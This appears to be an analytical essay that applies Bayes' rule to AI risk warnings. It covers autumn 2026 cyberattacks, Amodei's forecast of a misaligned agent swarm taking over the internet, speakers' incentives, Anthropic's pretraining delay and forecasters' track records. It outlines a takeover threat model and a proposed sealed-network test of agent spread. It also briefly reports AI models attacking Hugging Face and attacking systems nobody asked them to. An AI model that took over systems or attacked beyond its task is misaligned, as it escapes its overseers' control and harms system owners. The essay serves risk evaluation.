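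The timing of the failures did little to distinguish an attack from hurried repairs, because companies that rush to install the same repairs will also fail in the same week. Still, people who suspected an attack were probably impressed that so many organisations failed together. Past outages were a better guide. In January 2023 the aviation agency halted departures nationwide after contractors accidentally deleted files while trying to fix a database. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded thousands of flights and disrupted hospitals. Neither was an attack, though many people first suspected hackers.

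The officials' statement should reduce suspicion without ending it. Suppose officials would rule out an attack 95% of the time if there had been none, and 30% of the time if there had been one, because they had missed it or wanted to hide it. Someone who had put the chance of an attack at 50% should then lower it to about 24%. Detailed accounts from the companies of which update failed and how would lower it much further.

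Even if every outage came from a repair, AI helped cause them, because it found flaws faster than people could fix them safely. A count of attacks alone would miss this harm. But the outages are not evidence for or against the claim that a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

### Comparing the three explanations

Bayes' rule can combine this evidence. The percentages below are guesses, meant only to show how the reasoning works. Each is the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation at the top of the column is true.

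| Evidence from autumn 2026 | A real break | Faster familiar crime | An inflated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials in several countries report a sharp rise | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| The methods are known, and good practice stops nearly all of them | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| No mass break-ins through PHP2Shell by the end of October | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Hackers steal $6.3 billion, mostly by old methods | 30% | 30% | 20% |
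| All four together | 1.4% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Probability afterwards, from equal starting chances | 13% | 76% | 11% |

The Japanese, British and American reports share one row because they may partly describe the same attackers and so are not independent. The table omits the November outages because hurried repairs were about equally likely under all three explanations.

The starting chances don't matter much. Someone who began with 60% on a real break, 30% on faster crime and 10% on an inflated threat would end at 24%, 72% and 4%. Someone who began at 10%, 30% and 60%, in the same order, would end at 4%, 74% and 22%. People who disagreed strongly in September should therefore have moved much closer together by December.

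The guesses in the table matter more. If better reporting explains much of the official rise, the 10% in the first row is too low. Raising it to 30% increases the final probability of an inflated threat from 11% to 28% and lowers the probability of faster crime to 62%. Security agencies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many separate attacks their reports cover.

A person can accept that familiar crime has sped up and still think a particular alarm was excessive, such as the one in October over abandoned websites. Faster crime could also become a break with the past, for instance if criminals attacked so often that small organisations could not keep working however carefully they followed the usual advice.

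None of this is strong evidence for or against Amodei's forecast. People chose the targets in the autumn's known attacks, and many of those attacks used cheap open models, which AISI had found to be several months behind the best closed ones. Amodei was worried about more capable agents that attack without anyone's permission. The July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the relevant evidence, and he had already taken them into account.

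### What would count by September 2027

A takeover of much of the internet by a swarm of misaligned agents would confirm the forecast. Showing the forecast to be wrong is harder, because agents could have the ability without using it. Suppose a swarm capable of a takeover would have a 20% chance of attempting one by September 2027. The chance of a year without a takeover would then be 80% if Amodei is right and nearly 100% if he is wrong. Someone who began 50% confident in the forecast should fall only to about 44%.

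Better evidence would come from testing the ability itself. Researchers could build a sealed network of many different kinds of machine, with defenders who repair flaws and remove intruders, and see how far a swarm of the best agents can spread. Several results would count in favour of the forecast:

- The agents take over most of the machines, including kinds that share no software.
- They keep control for weeks while the defenders try to remove them.
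- They find or steal enough computing power to keep themselves running, which would remove the limit that Lee described.

A real botnet that did these things would be even stronger evidence, if it were larger or more varied than Conficker and the agents were directing it themselves. A worm that people wrote with AI's help would not be enough. Calif's researchers made such a worm in 2026, and it could spread through WeChat accounts without the victims clicking on anything. The forecast will have been wrong about the timing if the best agents of September 2027 still lose control of the test network once its defenders install ordinary fixes, or stop working when an AI company closes their accounts.

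The condition about misalignment could make the forecast impossible to test. If companies train their next agents to behave much better and no takeover follows, Amodei can say that the danger was real and that people prevented it, which is the preparedness paradox again. To avoid this, researchers should measure misalignment separately from ability. They can measure misalignment by recording how often agents attack systems that nobody asked them to attack, and ability by testing what a swarm could do if told to spread.

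Outsiders are now better placed to collect such evidence. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that independent evaluators with access like an employee's have begun work at Anthropic. They could help define, before March 2027, how large a takeover would have to be, how long it would have to last and how much misalignment would satisfy the condition. Without such definitions, people will interpret the next large theft or outage, or a quiet year, according to what they already believe about the forecast.

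## How much should it count who gives the warning?

Amodei, who warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, runs a company that sells AI agents. Most people can't check such a forecast themselves, so they have to judge it partly by who is making it. Some trust Amodei because he has inside knowledge of the technology, while others distrust him because he profits from it.

### Warnings as evidence

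A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. It therefore has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence.

Suppose the owner of a security company would warn of a coming wave of cyberattacks 90% of the time if there was one and 80% of the time if there wasn't, because fear brings him customers either way. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so it should raise the estimated chance of a wave from 10% to only 11%. Suppose also that an employee of an AI company would lose her job for saying publicly that its models were dangerous, so she would say it 30% of the time if they were and 3% of the time if they weren't. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it should raise the estimated chance that the models are dangerous from 10% to 53%.

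A person's failure to give a warning is also evidence. If the security company's owner said nothing about an attack, someone who started at 10% should drop to 5%, because he so rarely misses a chance to warn. The employee's silence should lower the figure only to 7%, since most people in her position keep quiet whatever the truth is.

*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) includes both kinds of speaker. VandeHei and Allen talked to more than 50 leaders in government, business and AI, all of whom expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. One of them, Horacio Rozanski, advised taking "as many precautions as you can". He runs Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity to the US government, so he resembles the owner in the example. The hedge fund Bridgewater wrote that it was managing money assuming a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising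 attack within a year. That forecast deserves more weight, because Bridgewater gives up some profit if it is wrong. How much more depends on how much money it moved, and a fund may also publish a striking forecast to attract clients.

A warning that requires personal sacrifice is good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. Suppose researchers come to believe in a danger 60% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it is not. Half of those who believe in it speak out, and nobody else does. A researcher then has a 30% chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not, so a warning is three times as likely if the danger is real. No sacrifice could raise that ratio, because losing a salary does not improve anyone's judgement.

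### Interests on both sides

An AI company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that the product is powerful. The warning brings free publicity, and it may lead to rules that are too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. These are familiar reasons to suspect threat inflation.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed, including that the companies wanted to shape the rules in their own favour and that the signatories were showing off their virtue. Critics also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop on their own.

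That last objection is weaker than it sounds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, so even a sincerely frightened company might sign a letter asking the government to slow everyone down. But a company that wanted favourable rules might sign the same letter, and signing requires little of either company, so the letter is weak evidence either way.

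People who dismiss the risk have interests too. Companies that sell chips or AI models would lose business if governments limited training. Yann LeCun, who has compared fears of AI with fears of coffee, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on an alternative to language models. He benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, writes books and a newsletter for readers who expect criticism. Non-profit groups that warn about AI also have an interest, because they need donors who are worried about it. All these people may believe what they say, but their audiences should allow for the chance that they would say it even if they didn't.

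Amodei also offers reassurance, writing in his second essay on pacing that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause, disagrees, arguing in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism instead of arguing for it. Amodei says he would stop if he thought AI could not be built safely, so while he runs an AI company he is likely to say that it can be, whether or not that is true. Anyone who discounts his warnings because of his job should discount this reassurance at least as much.

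### Motive and argument

A motive is a reason to give less weight to someone's word, but it does not make their argument wrong. A roofer who says a house needs a new roof might say so about any house. If he takes the owner up a ladder and points to a hole, his motive no longer matters, because the owner can see the hole. Similarly, Firefox's developers could examine and fix the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found without deciding whether Anthropic was honest.

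Even when people who give a warning show their evidence, they choose which evidence to show and may leave out anything that suggests the risk is smaller. Their motives also matter for anything the audience cannot check, such as the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its research.

People often confuse whether someone is sincere with whether what they propose is a good idea. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's proposal for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI was "a genuine call to slow down". He thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to continue at full speed. Even if he was right about Amodei, a slowdown could still be a good idea.

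### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. The delay was a greater sacrifice than a letter, and Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

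Forecasters outside the company thought it would have little effect on the danger. Lifland reports that his group's forecasting model put the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The delay is small because Anthropic's research continues, so the run that starts in January can use what its staff learn in the meantime. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better ones. The same forecasters think this could matter more, because it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over that research. Lifland's group wants a pause, which gives it a reason to call Anthropic's measures inadequate, but it has put its forecasting model online, where others can change the assumptions.

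The forecasters' two or three days measure how much the world gains from the delay. How strongly the delay shows what Anthropic believes depends on how much Anthropic loses by it. The loss is probably less than six weeks of progress, because the research continues, but more than two or three days, because customers will get the next model later. Amodei also writes that responsible practices have helped Anthropic recruit staff and sometimes help with customers and the media, so Anthropic may recover some of the loss. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safe, which may be harder to recover from.

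Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company would take such steps if it sincerely feared its next model, and a 10% chance if it mainly wanted good publicity. The steps are then three times as likely from a sincere company, which counts against Giansiracusa's suspicion. They add little to the evidence that the danger is real, because Anthropic had said for years that it was worried, and the delay shows only that it probably meant what it said.

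Outsiders also can't tell whether the run would otherwise have started in November, because companies postpone projects for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of chips. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Verification would strengthen the delay as a signal as well as a policy. If the independent evaluators now working at Anthropic confirmed that the run had been ready and the chips available, publicity or a shortage would be a less likely explanation for the delay.

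OpenAI paused its training too, but under more pressure. Axios reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said its models' attack on Hugging Face had forced the pause. A pause after an accident is weaker evidence of what a company expects from future models, because almost any company would want to find out what went wrong.

### Researchers who leave

Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* traces the alarm of September 2026 to Jacob Coxon, the 27-year-old who resigned from Anthropic and put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. He had worked on pretraining for three years, so he knew how companies build these models, and he gave up a job that most people in his field would want.

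When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, but he did not know that would happen when he refused, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere.

One such resignation is still weak evidence of danger, because so many people could have resigned. Suppose AI companies employ 2,000 researchers, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaving with a public warning in a given year even if there is little danger. The chance that at least one does is then 86%. If the danger is real and each researcher's chance is ten times as high, at least one warning is practically certain. The news that somebody has resigned with a public warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, however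 much that person gave up.

The number of such resignations is more informative. In this example, about two researchers a year would leave with a warning if there was little danger, and about 20 if there was a lot. But the researchers who leave might be reacting to one another or to the same event. Companies also hire some researchers to work on safety, and these people tend to be worried about AI before they arrive.

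### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Another way to judge speakers is by how often they have been right. The best attempt to do this for dangers to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events up to about two years ahead, and 89 experts, mostly specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

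Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* reports that the two groups differed most on AI. Their median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
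| Any cause leads to human extinction | 1% | 6% |

The specialists in the first two rows are the AI specialists, and those in the last two come from all the fields.

Months of argument changed very few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

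The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophe.

Forecasts of such small probabilities can also depend on the wording of the question. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples. Superforecasters and specialists are more used to thinking about probabilities, so the wording probably affected them less, but nobody knows how much less.

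### Scoring the two groups

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters more so. Four questions asked how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the average probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

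| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, questions from 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results are closer to one result than to four independent ones, because all four scores rose as language models improved faster than people expected. Going by the averages, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1 in the specialists' favour, which is a modest reason to prefer their view of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

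Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the specialists were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may expect rapid progress in whatever field they study, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field does advance quickly.

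But the AI forecasts fit an earlier pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated AI's scores. By the second year, the researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

### The record of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario contains many numbers, so it is easier to score for accuracy than most warnings.

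Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, have done much of the scoring of its predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress would take about eighteen months. They had predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems on a well-known programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Their revenue prediction was closer. They expected the leading company to have annual revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

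Newer data improved the score. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the world was five months ahead of the scenario on this one measure.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because it depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up. It also surprised the forecasters. They had published new forecasts less than three months earlier, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. People who grade their own predictions may also be generous to themselves, though in February these forecasters published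 a grade that embarrassed them.

### The record of the sceptics

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) similarly counts "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the past 18 months of progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Most of what they had promised within six months took six to 18 months.

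Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. At the end of 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median date was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

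Nobody seems to have scored the prominent sceptics' predictions as systematically as those in "AI 2027", but some of their specific claims have failed. In 2022 LeCun said that no language model trained on text alone, even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Models could soon give the right answer when asked about this. Hanson lost his bet about how much money language models would make.

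Sceptics have also been right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had reached a verdict on five well-known predictions by September. Only the prediction of a gold medal in mathematics had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus had offered to bet Musk $1 million against it, and would have won. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there has been none.

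The website's 20% is compatible with Todd's more favorable view of company leaders. The website collects the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and it counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a complete failure. That scoring is fair to someone who planned around the date, but it hides how close the forecaster came.

### From capability to catastrophe

A good record on capabilities is a reason to listen to someone about when AI will be able to do a given task. To forecast a catastrophe, people also have to judge what happens afterwards:

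P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe if AI becomes very capable)

This leaves out disasters caused by weaker AI, but it shows why the scores can settle so little, because every result so far concerns the first factor and much of the disagreement is about the second. When the tournament's organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AI as capable as humans would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. So even if they conceded that they had been wrong about the speed of AI, their estimate would still be well below the AI specialists' 3%.

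"AI 2027" has the same limit. It has two endings: people slow down and keep control, or companies race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone. The endings share events until late 2027, so the story's accuracy so far is no evidence for one over the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so knowing who forecast accurately is of little help in judging the risk of extinction. The people most and least worried about AI had made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 short-term questions, so the answers could hardly favour either side.

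The institute also tried scoring participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. But predicting what other people think about extinction is a different skill from predicting whether it will happen, and a whole group can be wrong, as both groups were about mathematics.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Robert de Neufville, who now works with a company that builds such systems, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that language models had come close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier he had written that they could not compete. Alexander adds that researchers still have to find out how far this skill carries over to less ordinary questions. They cannot test it for extinction, because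 no forecaster, human or machine, has a record of predicting extinctions.
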